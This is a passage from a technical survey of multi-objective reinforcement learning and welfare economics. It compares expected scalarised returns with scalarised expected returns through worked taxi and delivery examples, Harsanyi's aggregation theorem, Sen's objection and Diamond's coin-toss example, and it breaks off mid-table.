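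These experiments cover one tiny problem and one utility function, and the function's sharp threshold probably makes the noise worse than a smooth function would. Ding and colleagues also look only for deterministic policies. Under a stochastic policy that teleports to B with probability 0.8, flies there indirectly otherwise, and always returns indirectly, the agent succeeds exactly 88% of the time and takes 11.2 units on average, well below 14.5. A linear program over visit frequencies would find this policy directly, since the threshold is one more linear constraint.

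### ESR: keeping track of the accumulated return

Under ESR the agent can ignore other runs, because the score is an average of separate scores for each run. What it can't ignore is the *accumulated return* $R$, the vector of rewards that it has already collected in the current one. Peng and colleagues prove that the accumulated return, the state and the number of steps left are all it needs to know about the past. If $T$ is the length of the run and $t$ the number of steps left, the best achievable expected utility satisfies

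$$V(s,R,0) = u(R)$$

$$V(s,R,t) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\; V\big(s',\, R+\gamma^{T-t}r(s,a),\, t-1\big)$$

This is a Bellman equation on an enlarged state. Each reward updates $R$ instead of appearing as a separate term in a sum, and the algorithm applies $u$ only once, at the end. Because the equation takes a maximum over single actions, some deterministic policy is optimal on the enlarged state.

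Kim and colleagues show the effect of the accumulated return by changing the opening reward of the three-action problem from (0, 0) to (2, 0). The possible totals become (11, 1), (6, 4) and (3, 9), with products 11, 24 and 27. The best action therefore changes from $a_2$ to $a_3$, even though the agent chooses in the same state and can still earn the same rewards.

If every run opened with (2, 0), a designer could write $a_3$ into the policy, but the agent needs memory when the opening reward varies. Suppose the opening reward is equally likely to be (0, 0) or (2, 0). An agent that can't tell the two cases apart does best with $a_2$, for an expected utility of ½(log 16 + log 24) ≈ 2.98. If the agent remembers the opening reward, it can take $a_2$ after (0, 0) and $a_3$ after (2, 0), which raises the expected utility to ½(log 16 + log 27) ≈ 3.03.

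The best policy under SER also changes, but it depends only on the average opening reward, so the designer can compute it before the run. If the opening reward is always (2, 0), the best probability of $a_1$ falls from 1/2 to 3/8, for an average return of (6, 6).

The accumulated return can also lead an agent to take more risk. Hayes, Reymond and colleagues (2022), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithms for Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of investment bankers before the 2008 crash who had a guaranteed salary and a performance-based bonus. A banker who was already losing money could still earn a bonus only by following an increasingly risky strategy. The utility function under this pay scheme is flat over losses and rises above some level of profit, so it isn't concave.

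### A reward that adds up to the utility of the run

The recursion delivers all of its utility in the last step, which makes learning slow if runs are long. Kim and colleagues spread it over the run by rewarding each action with the amount by which it raises the utility of the accumulated return:

$$\tilde r_t = u(R_t + r_t) - u(R_t)$$

Here $R_t$ is the accumulated return before step $t$ and $r_t$ is the new reward vector. Since $R_t + r_t$ is simply $R_{t+1}$, each term cancels part of the next, and the sum *telescopes*:

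$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \tilde r_t = u(R_H) - u(R_0) = u(G) - u(0)$$

The constant $u(0)$ doesn't affect the ranking of policies, and Kim and colleagues remove it by setting the first reward to $u(r_0)$. An agent that maximizes the expected sum of the new rewards therefore maximizes ESR. The new rewards are scalars, so any standard method works once the agent's state includes $R_t$. If the original problem discounts later rewards, $R_t$ should include the discount, and the learner shouldn't apply it again. With a linear $u$, the new reward is $u(r_t)$, which doesn't depend on the accumulated return.

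Peng and colleagues use a small taxi problem to show how such a reward behaves. The taxi starts in neighbourhood A with three time slots, and driving to neighbourhood B takes one of them. It can serve three rides in A for a return of (3, 0), two in B for (0, 2), or one in each for (1, 1). With the utility $u(x) = \ln(x_1+1) + \ln(x_2+1)$, a version of logarithmic Nash welfare that stays finite at zero, the first ride in A earns ln 2 ≈ 0.69, the second 0.41 and the third 0.29, while a first ride in B earns 0.69 however many the taxi has served in A. The next ride therefore earns more in whichever neighbourhood has had fewer rides.

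The added 1 can change the ranking, though. Three rides in A and none in B score ln 4, the same as one ride in each neighbourhood, although true Nash welfare ranks (3, 0) at the bottom. Adding 0.1 instead of 1 makes (1, 1) score higher than (3, 0) again.

In a larger taxi problem with two groups of passengers and 50 steps, Kim and colleagues compared learned policies over 100 runs. The ESR policy served both groups in every run. The SER policy served only one group per run, and which group it served varied at random between runs. In one situation halfway through a run, when the taxi had served the first group three times, the ESR policy switched to the second group while the SER policy continued with the first.

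### The cost of the larger state

The computation needed for the recursion grows with the number of values of the accumulated return $R$ it has to cover. If each objective can gain 0 or 1 per step, there are up to 101 possible totals per objective after 100 steps, so two objectives give about 10,000 combinations and five give about 10 billion. With discounting or fractional rewards, almost every history may lead to a different $R$.

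Peng and colleagues deal with this by rounding. Their algorithm, Reward-Aware Value Iteration, rounds each component of $R$ down to a multiple of a step size $\alpha$ and solves the recursion on the resulting grid. They give the running time as

$$O\big(|S|^2\,|A|\,(T/\alpha)^d\big)$$

where $d$ is the number of objectives. (By a direct count, the loop over time steps seems to add another factor of roughly $T$.) The alternative of listing every possible history takes time exponential in $T$.

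The approximation guarantee assumes that every reward lies between 0 and 1 and that the utility function is uniformly continuous. That means that for any tolerance $\varepsilon$ there is a distance $\delta_\varepsilon$ such that two returns closer than $\delta_\varepsilon$, adding up the differences over all objectives, differ in utility by less than $\varepsilon$. Over $T$ steps, rounding can remove at most $T d \alpha$ in total. With $\alpha = \delta_\varepsilon/(Td)$ the loss stays within $\delta_\varepsilon$, and Peng and colleagues prove that the policy's expected utility is at most $\varepsilon$ below the optimum, in time

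$$O\big(|S|^2\,|A|\,(d\,T^2/\delta_\varepsilon)^d\big)$$

The method is polynomial in the number of states and actions but exponential in the number of objectives. For the utility function with the added 1, $\delta_\varepsilon = \varepsilon/d$. With two objectives, 100 steps and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the step size is 0.00025, and the grid has 160 billion points for each state. When each objective represents a different person, the method is practical for only a handful of people.

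In practice, Peng and colleagues used a much coarser step size of 1. They tested two kinds of task: a taxi serving two to five queues of passengers, and a scavenger that collects resources while avoiding enemies. Compared with four simpler algorithms, theirs had the highest average in 19 of 22 comparisons. For Nash welfare (as a geometric mean), it scored 7.56 with two queues, compared with 6.41 for the best alternative, and 2.31 with five queues, compared with 1.18. A learner with a linear utility function scored zero in both cases because it never served some queues.

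In one of the algorithm's three defeats, with two queues and the worst-off queue as the measure, it scored 3.0, while a simple scheme that switched between single-queue policies scored 4.1. An optimal policy could not lose on the same problem, so either the coarse rounding lowered the algorithm's score or the test conditions differed in some way. The environments were also deterministic, so the experiments test how well the algorithm balances objectives within a run, but not how it handles chance.

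The basic algorithm requires the transition probabilities as input. Peng and colleagues add a version that explores until it has estimated them accurately enough, with a similar guarantee. Both versions assume that the state and action determine the reward. If rewards are random and $u$ is non-linear, learning the average reward isn't enough.

### Learning from runs and simulations

For large problems, researchers have adapted methods that learn from experience without a grid. Diederik Roijers, Denis Steckelmacher and Ann Nowé introduced *expected utility policy gradient* (EUPG) in 2018. A policy-gradient method adjusts the policy's parameters so that actions from successful runs become more likely. In the notation of Hayes and colleagues, EUPG minimizes

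$$-\sum_t u(R_t^- + R_t^+)\,\log \pi(a_t\mid s_t, R_t^-, t)$$

where $R_t^-$ is the return collected before step $t$ and $R_t^+$ the return from then on. The policy can see the accumulated return, and the method applies $u$ to the total. But that total is the same at every step of a run, so every action in the run gets the same credit, and the method needs many runs to find out which actions mattered. Subtracting $u(R_t^-)$ from the weight, which amounts to using the telescoping reward, would leave the average gradient unchanged and should often reduce the noise.

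Mathieu Reymond and colleagues extended EUPG to an *actor-critic* method, in which a second network (the critic) predicts future returns so the policy can improve before a run ends. Their critic predicts the whole distribution of return vectors, because expected utility can't be computed from an average vector.

Hayes and colleagues instead use *Monte Carlo tree search*, which plans by simulating many possible continuations from the current state and building a tree of the promising ones. They add the accumulated return to each simulated future return before applying $u$. One version gives a bonus to branches it has rarely tried. The other keeps several rough estimates of each branch's expected utility and, after each simulation, updates a random subset of them, half on average. It follows the branch whose randomly drawn estimate is highest. Hayes and colleagues report that both versions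 outperform earlier ESR methods on multi-objective problems. However, tree search needs a simulator and has to plan again before each action.

### Several agents with one total

The accumulated return is harder to obtain when several agents work together. *Fairness in Cooperative Multi-objective Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning using Expected Utility* (Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues, 2026) studies teams whose members all receive the same reward vector but see only part of the environment. It applies the product form of Nash welfare to each run's return. In its decentralized version of EUPG, each agent trains its own policy, which depends on what the agent has observed and on the team's accumulated return.

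In one task, two agents deliver supplies to two types of household, with up to two deliveries each. The best outcome serves two households of each type and has a product of 4, and decentralized EUPG came close to it. With three agents, three types and nine deliveries, an even split of (3, 3, 3) gives 27, while (4, 3, 2) gives 24. The agents reached an average of about 25. Chouaki and colleagues conclude that the learned policies must be fair, because only the even split scores above 24. An average of 25 does prove that some runs ended evenly, but a third of runs at 27 and the rest at 24 would produce the same figure. (Discounting probably explains part of the shortfall from 27.)

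An actor-critic method with one central controller learned these delivery tasks fastest, but its decentralized version never improved on its starting policy. Chouaki and colleagues suspect that each agent's critic couldn't predict returns that depended on everyone's actions. Independent learners that received the utility of the run as a single reward at the end also failed. In a continuous task where walkers must carry a package and keep it level, decentralized EUPG did better than the central controllers.

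During training, a computer can give every agent the team's total return. After deployment, each agent has access only to its own total. Chouaki and colleagues let agents exchange their totals whenever they are within range of each other. Each agent adds its own total to the latest figures from its teammates and uses the sum as an estimate of the team's total. In a task with two agents, three objectives and random rewards, this did somewhat worse than using the true total but better than using no accumulated return. The method needs a great deal of training data, and the researchers consider it suitable only for small numbers of agents and objectives.

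### When nobody knows the utility function yet

All of these methods assume that the designer knows $u$ beforehand. Often the user can't state their preferences until they see the options, like a traveller who has not decided how much a faster trip is worth. The algorithm then has to find a set of policies from which the user can choose later. Under SER this is a *coverage set*, which contains an optimal policy for every utility function the user might have. If the designer knows only that $u$ is increasing, the algorithm need only keep the policies whose average returns are not Pareto-dominated.

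The set depends on whether the agent may randomize. In the three-action problem, none of (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9) dominates another, so all three actions belong in the set if policies must be deterministic. If the agent may randomize, choosing the first and third actions with equal probability gives an expected return of (5, 5), which dominates (4, 4). The designer can then discard $a_2$ under SER, but not under ESR, where it is the best choice for a user with logarithmic Nash welfare.

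*Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2021) gives another example of how averages can be misleading under ESR. One lottery gives (4, 3) or (2, 3) with equal probability, for an average of (3, 3). Another gives (1, 3) with probability 0.9 and (10, 2) with probability 0.1, for an average of (1.9, 2.9), which is lower on both objectives. Yet under ESR, a user with utility $u(x) = x_1^2 + x_2^2$ prefers the second lottery, with an expected utility of 19.4 compared to 19, because of its small chance of a 10 on the first objective.

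So under ESR the comparison has to use the whole distribution of returns. Hayes and colleagues start from *first-order stochastic dominance*, a standard tool in economics. For a single objective, a random return $X$ dominates $Y$ if it is at least as likely to exceed every possible level:

$$P(X > z) \ge P(Y > z) \quad \text{for all } z$$

If $X$ dominates $Y$, every user with an increasing utility function likes $X$ at least as much as $Y$. Dominance also implies that $X$ has at least as high an average, but a higher average doesn't imply dominance. On the first objective in the example, the lottery with the higher average is more likely to exceed 1.5 but less likely to exceed 5, so neither lottery dominates the other and the algorithm has to keep both.

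With several objectives the test needs more care, because a gamble that is more likely to exceed given levels on all objectives at once is not necessarily better for every possible user. For example, suppose one gamble returns (0, 0) or (1, 1) and another returns (1, 0) or (0, 1), both at even odds. For any pair of levels, the first gamble is at least as likely as the second to exceed both. But a user whose utility is 1 if either objective reaches 1, and 0 otherwise, prefers the second gamble because it always gives them a utility of 1.

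Hayes and colleagues build on stochastic dominance to define *ESR dominance*, and they call the set of undominated policies the *ESR set*. Later research on the "distributional undominated set" also compares whole distributions instead of averages. Hayes and colleagues have in mind decisions such as a town's choice between a gas plant and battery storage, which the town will make only once, perhaps before its residents agree on how to weigh emissions against reliability. When they wrote, no algorithm could learn a set of policies for ESR. Their algorithm can, but only for problems with a single decision, where the agent can estimate each option's distribution by trying it repeatedly. In longer problems, it would have to compare the return distributions of whole policies, which can far outnumber the options in a single decision.

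## Harsanyi's theorem and the match with ex ante and ex post welfare

Suppose each component of the return is a different person's welfare, and $u$ is a welfare function. A planner who uses SER then evaluates people's expected welfare, while one who uses ESR evaluates the distributions of welfare that result.

Welfare economists call these two procedures *ex ante* and *ex post*. Mongin and Pivato's survey of the field, *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, describes both as criteria for equality. The *ex ante* criterion computes each person's expected utility, then measures how evenly those expected utilities are spread. The *ex post* criterion measures the spread of utilities in each possible state of the world, then accounts for the uncertainty.

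| | SER | ESR |
|---|---|---|
| Score with $n$ people | $u(E[G_1],\dots,E[G_n])$ | $E[u(G_1,\dots,G_n)]$ |
| First step | Average each person's welfare over runs | Apply $u$ to everyone's welfare in one run |
| What the planner compares | People's prospects | The distributions that result |
| Name in welfare economics | Ex ante | Ex post |

Reinforcement learning researchers use both forms and call both fair. *FairDICE* (2025) adds up concave functions of each objective's expected return, which is the ex ante form. Fan, Tian and Peng (2022), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, maximize the expected Nash welfare of the total rewards, which is the ex post form.

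### Utilities from gambles

The implications of this match depend on what the welfare numbers measure. This literature usually uses von Neumann-Morgenstern utility, which is derived from a person's choices between gambles. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) illustrates it with an example. Suppose Ann likes bananas best and coconuts least, with utilities set at 1 and 0. If she is indifferent between a strawberry and a gamble with a 70% chance of a banana and a 30% chance of a coconut, then a strawberry has a utility of 0.7 for her.

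Expected utilities calculated from these numbers rank all other gambles as Ann does if her preferences satisfy four axioms. The first three are that she can compare any two gambles, that her preferences are transitive, and that no outcome is so good or bad that tiny probabilities of it outweigh everything else (continuity). The fourth, *independence*, is the one people dispute. It requires that if she prefers one gamble to another, mixing the same chance of a third gamble into both doesn't change her preference.

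The choice of bananas and coconuts as endpoints was arbitrary. Ann's utilities represent her preferences equally well if she multiplies them all by the same positive number or adds the same constant to each.

### The aggregation theorem

The economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, asked what a planner's ranking of gambles must look like if it depends on people's utilities. His theorem, in its usual modern form, has these assumptions:

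- Each person's ranking of gambles satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
- The planner's ranking satisfies them too.
- Everyone, including the planner, uses the same probabilities.
- The planner respects the ex ante Pareto principle. If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

It follows that the planner ranks gambles by a weighted sum of people's expected utilities. For every gamble $p$,

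$$W(p) = a_1 U_1(p) + a_2 U_2(p) + \dots + a_n U_n(p) + b$$

where $W$ is the planner's expected utility, the $U_i$ are those of the individuals, and the weights $a_i$ are positive.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a proof for two people that needs almost no mathematics. Let $W(a,b)$ be the planner's utility for an outcome that gives Ann a utility of $a$ and Bob a utility of $b$, both between 0 and 1, and set $W(0,0)=0$. Now compare two coin tosses. One gives $(a,b)$ on heads and $(0,0)$ on tails, and the other gives $(a,0)$ on heads and $(0,b)$ on tails. Ann has an even chance of $a$ either way, and Bob has an even chance of $b$, so neither of them cares which coin the planner tosses. By the Pareto principle the planner must be indifferent as well. Since the planner maximizes expected utility, this means that

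$$\tfrac12 W(a,b) + \tfrac12 W(0,0) = \tfrac12 W(a,0) + \tfrac12 W(0,b)$$

and therefore $W(a,b) = W(a,0) + W(0,b)$.

The rest follows from the way the utilities were built. For Ann, a sure utility of $a$ is exactly as good as a gamble that gives 1 with probability $a$ and 0 otherwise. If Bob gets 0 in either case, the planner has to agree with her, so $W(a,0) = a\,W(1,0)$. The same goes for Bob, and the result is

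$$W(a,b) = a\,W(1,0) + b\,W(0,1)$$

Egalitarians should look hardest at the step that compares the two coins. With the first coin, Ann and Bob do well or badly together, while with the second, exactly one of them does well. Someone who cares about equal outcomes might well prefer the first coin, but the Pareto principle rules this out because each person has the same prospects with either coin.

This proof takes for granted that outcomes such as $(a,0)$ exist. Hänni (2023), in *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem*, gives a proof that works for any finite set of outcomes. Write each person's utilities as a vector with one entry per outcome, and do the same for the planner. If the planner's vector is not a weighted sum of the others plus a constant, then there is a way to shift probability between outcomes that leaves everyone's expected utility unchanged but alters the planner's. The planner would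 then care about a change to which every person is indifferent. (According to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), Harsanyi's own proof contained a mistake, which is why later authors produced so many others.)

Hänni's argument uses only the indifference part of the Pareto principle, which allows negative weights. Harsanyi noted that ruling them out requires a further postulate. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, prefers to allow negative weights so that a planner can go against a sociopath's wishes when everyone else is indifferent.

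Harsanyi also reached a similar conclusion through his *impartial observer* argument. He argued that, to judge impartially, people should imagine having an equal chance of being anyone in society, with that person's tastes and circumstances, and choose whatever maximizes their expected utility. In the three-action problem with two people, such an observer values (9, 1) at $\tfrac12 \cdot 9 + \tfrac12 \cdot 1 = 5$ and (4, 4) at 4, and so prefers (9, 1) to (4, 4). The philosopher John Rawls agreed that people should choose without knowing who they are, but he rejected assigning probabilities to who they might be. His rule was to make the worst position as good as possible, which favours (4, 4).

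### Only a linear welfare function keeps both properties

Harsanyi's theorem applies directly to SER and ESR if the components of the return are utilities of this kind. Under SER, any strictly increasing $u$ satisfies the ex ante Pareto principle, because a policy that raises somebody's expected welfare and lowers nobody's also raises $u(E[G])$. Under ESR, the planner maximizes expected utility by definition, with $u(G)$ as the utility of a run.

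Suppose that a planner who uses ESR also wants to respect the Pareto principle. Take any two distributions of welfare, $x$ and $y$. A fair coin toss between them gives everyone the same expected welfare as the midpoint for certain, so the planner has to be indifferent:

$$u\Big(\frac{x+y}{2}\Big) = \tfrac12 u(x) + \tfrac12 u(y)$$

The left side is the SER score of the coin toss and the right side is its ESR score. A planner can therefore combine ESR with the Pareto principle only if SER and ESR give every such gamble the same score, which requires a continuous $u$ to be affine.

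With any other increasing function, an ESR planner will sometimes choose a policy that gives everyone worse prospects. The balanced action in the three-action problem is an example, since each person expects 4 from it but would expect 5 from the coin toss between (9, 1) and (1, 9).

A planner who uses SER with a non-linear function violates the independence axiom instead. Under logarithmic Nash welfare, (9, 1) and (1, 9) are equally good, since both score log 9. Independence requires a coin toss between them to be exactly as good as either, but SER gives the toss a score of log 25. The economist Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi's argument on the grounds that a planner should prefer such a coin toss.

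So anyone who wants a non-linear welfare function has to reject one of Harsanyi's assumptions, and theorists differ over which. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk cite both responses. Matthew Adler and Chris Sanchirico are among those who deny the Pareto principle for gambles but keep it for certain outcomes, which fits ESR. Diamond, and later Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal, denied that the planner has to satisfy independence, which fits SER.

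Under SER, a utility function can avoid the conflict without being linear. For example, $u(x) = (x_1+x_2)^2$ ranks policies exactly as $x_1+x_2$ does, at least when welfare is positive. Under ESR, the square can change the ranking. A coin toss between (0, 0) and (2, 2) scores 8, while (1.2, 1.2) for certain scores 5.76, even though the certain outcome gives both people higher expected welfare.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a related result for reinforcement learning about when a single reward that depends only on the state and action can replace several rewards and still give the same ranking of policies. If the original ranking depends on the expected returns, as it does under SER, a single reward can reproduce it only when it is equivalent to ranking policies by a weighted sum of those returns. For instance, maximizing the lowest expected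 return doesn't reduce to maximizing a single reward unless the same objective always has the lowest expected return.

Harsanyi's proof doesn't cover their case, because an environment may have infinitely many possible runs, and its policies can produce only some of the gambles over them. Their result concerns the ranking of all policies. If only the best policy matters, the restriction is much weaker, because any deterministic policy that depends only on the state is optimal for some single reward.

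Maximizing a weighted sum can still lead an agent to abandon its best plan if people discount the future at different rates. Pitis gives an example with two objectives, work and play, which could equally be the preferences of two people. A day of play is worth 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and a day of work is worth 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. The sum of the discounted totals is 1.0 for playing every day, 3.0 for working every day, and 3.2 for playing today and working every day after that. The agent therefore plays today, but tomorrow it faces the same comparison and plays again, so it ends up playing every day and getting 1.0. To follow the best plan, it has to remember that it has already played. The earlier observation that linear weights reduce the problem to an ordinary single-reward one therefore depends on a common discount factor.

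### Sen's objection about measurement

The economist Amartya Sen argued that Harsanyi had proved less than he claimed. The theorem adds up numbers that describe how people choose between gambles, and the axioms don't guarantee that these numbers measure welfare, which is what utilitarians want to add up.

Mongin and Pivato illustrate the gap with money. Suppose that someone prefers an even chance of \$1,000 or nothing to a sure \$500. In terms of utilities,

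$$U(1000) - U(500) > U(500) - U(0)$$

This only restates the choice. It does not show that the second \$500 adds more to the person's welfare than the first, because the person may get less out of the second \$500 but enjoy gambling.

In the three-action problem, suppose that the returns (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9) measure the welfare of two people, and that both are cautious, with utility for gambles equal to the logarithm of their welfare. The balanced action gives each person a utility of log 4 ≈ 1.39, while the coin toss gives each an expected utility of ½ log 9 + ½ log 1 ≈ 1.10. Both would prefer the balanced action for their own sake, even though the coin toss gives them more welfare on average.

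The roles of the two criteria are now reversed. An equally weighted sum of expected utilities equals the ESR score with logarithmic Nash welfare, so ESR picks the balanced action, which both people prefer. SER with Nash welfare picks the coin toss, which both like less. A planner who uses SER is sure to respect people's preferences between gambles only if each person wants to maximize the average of whatever the reward measures. For most rewards used in practice, such as the number of taxi rides a group of passengers gets, nobody has checked whether this is true. Someone who needs to get to work may strongly prefer one certain ride to an even chance of two or none.

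Sen defended his notion of welfare in an imaginary dialogue, which Greaves quotes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. He explained that his welfare numbers reflected introspection and didn't have to match anyone's observed behaviour. Harsanyi later objected that Sen was proposing to use the utilities from gambles for every decision while refusing to call them welfare, which he described as a "camouflage operation". Greaves sides with Harsanyi. She argues that before decision theory, words such as "well-being" didn't single out one numerical scale from several that rank outcomes in the same order. If she is right, Harsanyi was free to choose one of those scales, and the dispute is about what the word "welfare" means.

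Mongin and Pivato take a position in between. In their view, Sen's argument shows that the utilities might fail to measure welfare, and further axioms or evidence are needed to show whether they do. They also point out that part of Harsanyi's conclusion still holds, since the planner's ranking comes from adding up one term for each person, even if each term is a curved function of that person's welfare.

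Greaves may be right that the label is unimportant, but the example with the cautious pair still shows a practical problem for a designer choosing between SER and ESR. The designer has to know whether the curvature of $u$ reflects people's own caution or the planner's concern for equality, because the same formula can represent either.

Comparisons between people raise another measurement problem, because each person's utility scale has an arbitrary zero and unit. Harsanyi's formula still holds if these are changed, since changing a unit changes the corresponding weight and moving a zero adds a constant. But because the weights depend on the units, the planner can't use the formula to determine what equal weights would be. Sen called for a theorem in which the weights stay the same when people's utilities change, and Mongin (1994) tried to provide one by considering many possible sets of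 utilities at once.

Non-linear functions need even more information. If the planner adds 10 to both people's utilities, (9, 1) becomes (19, 11) and (4, 4) becomes (14, 14). The products change from 9 and 16 to 209 and 196, so Nash welfare now ranks the unequal outcome higher, even though neither person's ranking of gambles has changed. A designer who uses Nash welfare therefore needs a meaningful zero, such as the utility of receiving no service.

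### Where the correspondence fails

The components of a return often don't represent different people. Ding and colleagues use the example of a patient who has to weigh the chance of a cure against side effects. The ex ante Pareto principle is attractive because each person has a claim to good prospects, and this reason doesn't apply to objectives such as avoiding side effects.

The first step of the two-person proof is wrong for many pairs of goals. A shopper who wants shoes might have left shoes and right shoes as the two objectives. One coin toss gives the shopper a complete pair or nothing, and another gives a single left shoe or a single right shoe. The chance of a left shoe is the same in both tosses, and so is the chance of a right shoe, but only the first toss can produce a wearable pair. A shopper who maximizes expected utility will therefore use ESR with a non-linear $u$. This violates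 the Pareto principle between left and right shoes, but that is no reason to object. Pitis applies Harsanyi's theorem both to several people and to one person's competing interests, but the assumption about indifference is much stronger in the second case.

Components may also stand for groups. A taxi fleet can give two neighbourhoods the same expected number of rides, or even the same actual number in every run, and still leave the same household waiting every time.

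Even when each component is one person's welfare, the curve in $u$ under ESR expresses both an attitude to risk and an attitude to inequality. In *It's a matter of timescale*, Mertens and colleagues mention both, along with saturation, as things that $u$ might represent. The table illustrates this with the three versions of Nash welfare. It gives the ESR scores of a guaranteed outcome and two fair gambles, all with an average of (5, 5).

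| Version of Nash welfare | (5, 5) for certain | (9, 9) or (1, 1) | (9, 1) or (1, 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Logarithm of the product | log 25 ≈ 3.22 | log 9 ≈ 2.20 | log 9 ≈ 2.20 |
| Product | 25 | 41 | 9 |

In the middle column, the two people are always equal, so the only issue is risk. The geometric mean is neutral about this risk and lowers the score only when people end up unequal. The logarithm penalizes both gambles by the same amount, even though the first involves no inequality, because the expected logarithm of a product is a sum, $E[\log G_1] + E[\log G_2]$, in which each term depends only on one person's gamble. So expected logarithmic Nash welfare does not depend on whether people are lucky together or at each other's expense, even though it looks like a measure of fairness in outcomes.

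The logarithm of the product is twice the logarithm of the geometric mean, and the product is the geometric mean squared. All three versions therefore imply the same attitude to inequality within a run but different attitudes to risk. A designer can choose the two attitudes separately by starting with the geometric mean and applying an increasing function to it. A concave function adds risk aversion, as Skalse and Abate also describe in the standard treatment of a single utility.

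## Diamond's objection and the replies to it

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, a short comment on Harsanyi's paper, Diamond (1967) imagines a planner who can give an indivisible benefit to either A or B, who would gain equally from it. Under one policy, A gets the benefit for certain, so the welfare levels are (1, 0). Under the other, the planner tosses a fair coin, and the result is (1, 0) or (0, 1). A utilitarian planner adds up the welfare, gets 1 in every case, and is indifferent between the policies. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives B a "fair shake", and he concluded that a planner's ranking should not have to satisfy expected utility theory.

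This judgement is common. *Fairness and risk attitudes* (Bradley and Stefánsson, 2023) describes a hospital with one donated kidney and two patients who have the same need, would benefit equally and have waited equally long. Many people think the hospital should draw lots. *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) recalls the trial of Holmes, a seaman who helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck in 1841. The judge held that the crew should have chosen the victims by lot, partly because lots guard against partiality.

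That last reason is compatible with any criterion, since a biased official might pass over the person with the greater need. Diamond's example is harder because it involves no bias. A and B have equal needs, everyone trusts the planner, and the coin adds only a chance for B.

### Why ESR can't prefer the coin

The welfare function is the sum of square roots, $u(x) = \sqrt{x_1} + \sqrt{x_2}$. The table also includes a biased coin that favours A.

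| Policy | Expected welfare | SER | ESR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A for certain | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| A with probability 0.9, otherwise B | (0.9, 0.1) | 1.26 | 1 |
| Fair coin | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.41 | 1 |

SER ranks the policies as Diamond would, and it even gives some credit to the biased coin. ESR gives all three the same score, and a different welfare function would not help. Suppose that $u$ is symmetric, meaning that swapping two people's welfare levels leaves its value unchanged. Then $u(1,0)$ and $u(0,1)$ are the same number $k$, and if A gets the benefit with probability $p$,

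$$E[u(G)] = p\,k + (1-p)\,k = k$$

This proof doesn't use the curvature of $u$. A planner who cares only about the worst-off person is as indifferent as a utilitarian, because every possible outcome leaves one person with nothing. An asymmetric $u$ doesn't reproduce Diamond's judgement either, because under ESR a random choice between two policies never has a higher value than the better of the two.

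This result holds even if the planner rejects expected utility theory. As Mongin and Pivato point out, it requires only *statewise dominance*, the principle that a policy is at least as good as another if its outcome is at least as good however chance turns out. If the coin lands heads, A gets the benefit, as under the sure gift, and if it lands tails, B gets it, which is equally good. The two policies therefore tie, even for a planner who judges each policy by its worst outcome. To prefer the coin, a planner has to evaluate people's prospects first, as SER does with a non-linear $u$, or consider something besides who ends up with the benefit.

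### Harsanyi on rationality

Harsanyi replied in 1975 that a planner should meet the same standards of rationality as anyone else. He also suggested that people who find the utilitarian sum too inegalitarian should give up his assumption about respecting individual preferences and keep the rationality axioms. That advice leads to ESR with a curved welfare function, which can represent a dislike of unequal outcomes, but the proof shows that it can't represent a preference for the coin toss.

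Sen answered, in Mongin and Pivato's account, that the appeal to rationality begs the question. Diamond's example was meant to test whether rationality requires a planner to follow the expected utility axioms, so we can't assume those axioms when judging it. Sen seems right. Independence has an obvious appeal for one person's choices. Someone who likes tea and coffee equally has no reason to toss a coin between them, since they will drink one or the other. In Diamond's case a different person goes without in each outcome, and it is at least an open question whether the same reasoning applies.

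Harsanyi could still ask what should replace the axiom. Epstein and Segal give an answer. They keep the Pareto principle and assume that individuals maximize expected utility, but they put two other conditions on the planner in place of independence:

- If two policies are equally good, a lottery that gives them probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3 is as good as one with 2/3 and 1/3, and likewise for other odds.
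- If two policies are equally good, but somebody prefers the first and somebody else the second, a fair coin toss between them is better than either.

With a continuity condition, it follows that the planner's score is a quadratic function of people's expected utilities, which makes it a form of SER. For two people whom the planner treats alike, one example is

$$u(x) = \lambda\,(x_1^2 + x_2^2) + 2x_1x_2, \qquad 0 \le \lambda < 1$$

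In Diamond's case, the sure gift scores $\lambda$ and the coin scores $(1+\lambda)/2$, which is higher whenever $\lambda < 1$. At $\lambda = 1$ the formula would be the square of the sum, and the two policies would tie. Since the second condition generalizes Diamond's judgement, the theorem can't persuade anyone who rejects that judgement, but it does show that the judgement fits into a coherent ranking of policies.

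Sen had at first been more critical of Diamond, because the example requires comparing people's levels of welfare, while the utilitarian sum only requires comparing their gains and losses. If B were much better off than A whatever happened, a coin toss would seem a poor way to treat A. So Diamond's argument, like Nash welfare, requires a meaningful zero, and that zero has to mean the same for both people.

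### The lottery of birth

Harsanyi's other reply was that, before birth, B had as good a chance as A of becoming the person who now gets the benefit. He asked why an official lottery should be any fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature".

We can make this argument precise using the impartial observer from the previous section, who imagines having an even chance of being A or B. *Generalized Utilitarianism and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Theorem* (Grant, Kajii and colleagues, 2009) lays out the observer's chances roughly as follows.

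| Policy | Observer is | A gets the benefit | B gets the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A for certain | A | 1/2 | 0 |
| | B | 1/2 | 0 |
| Fair coin | A | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| | B | 1/4 | 1/4 |

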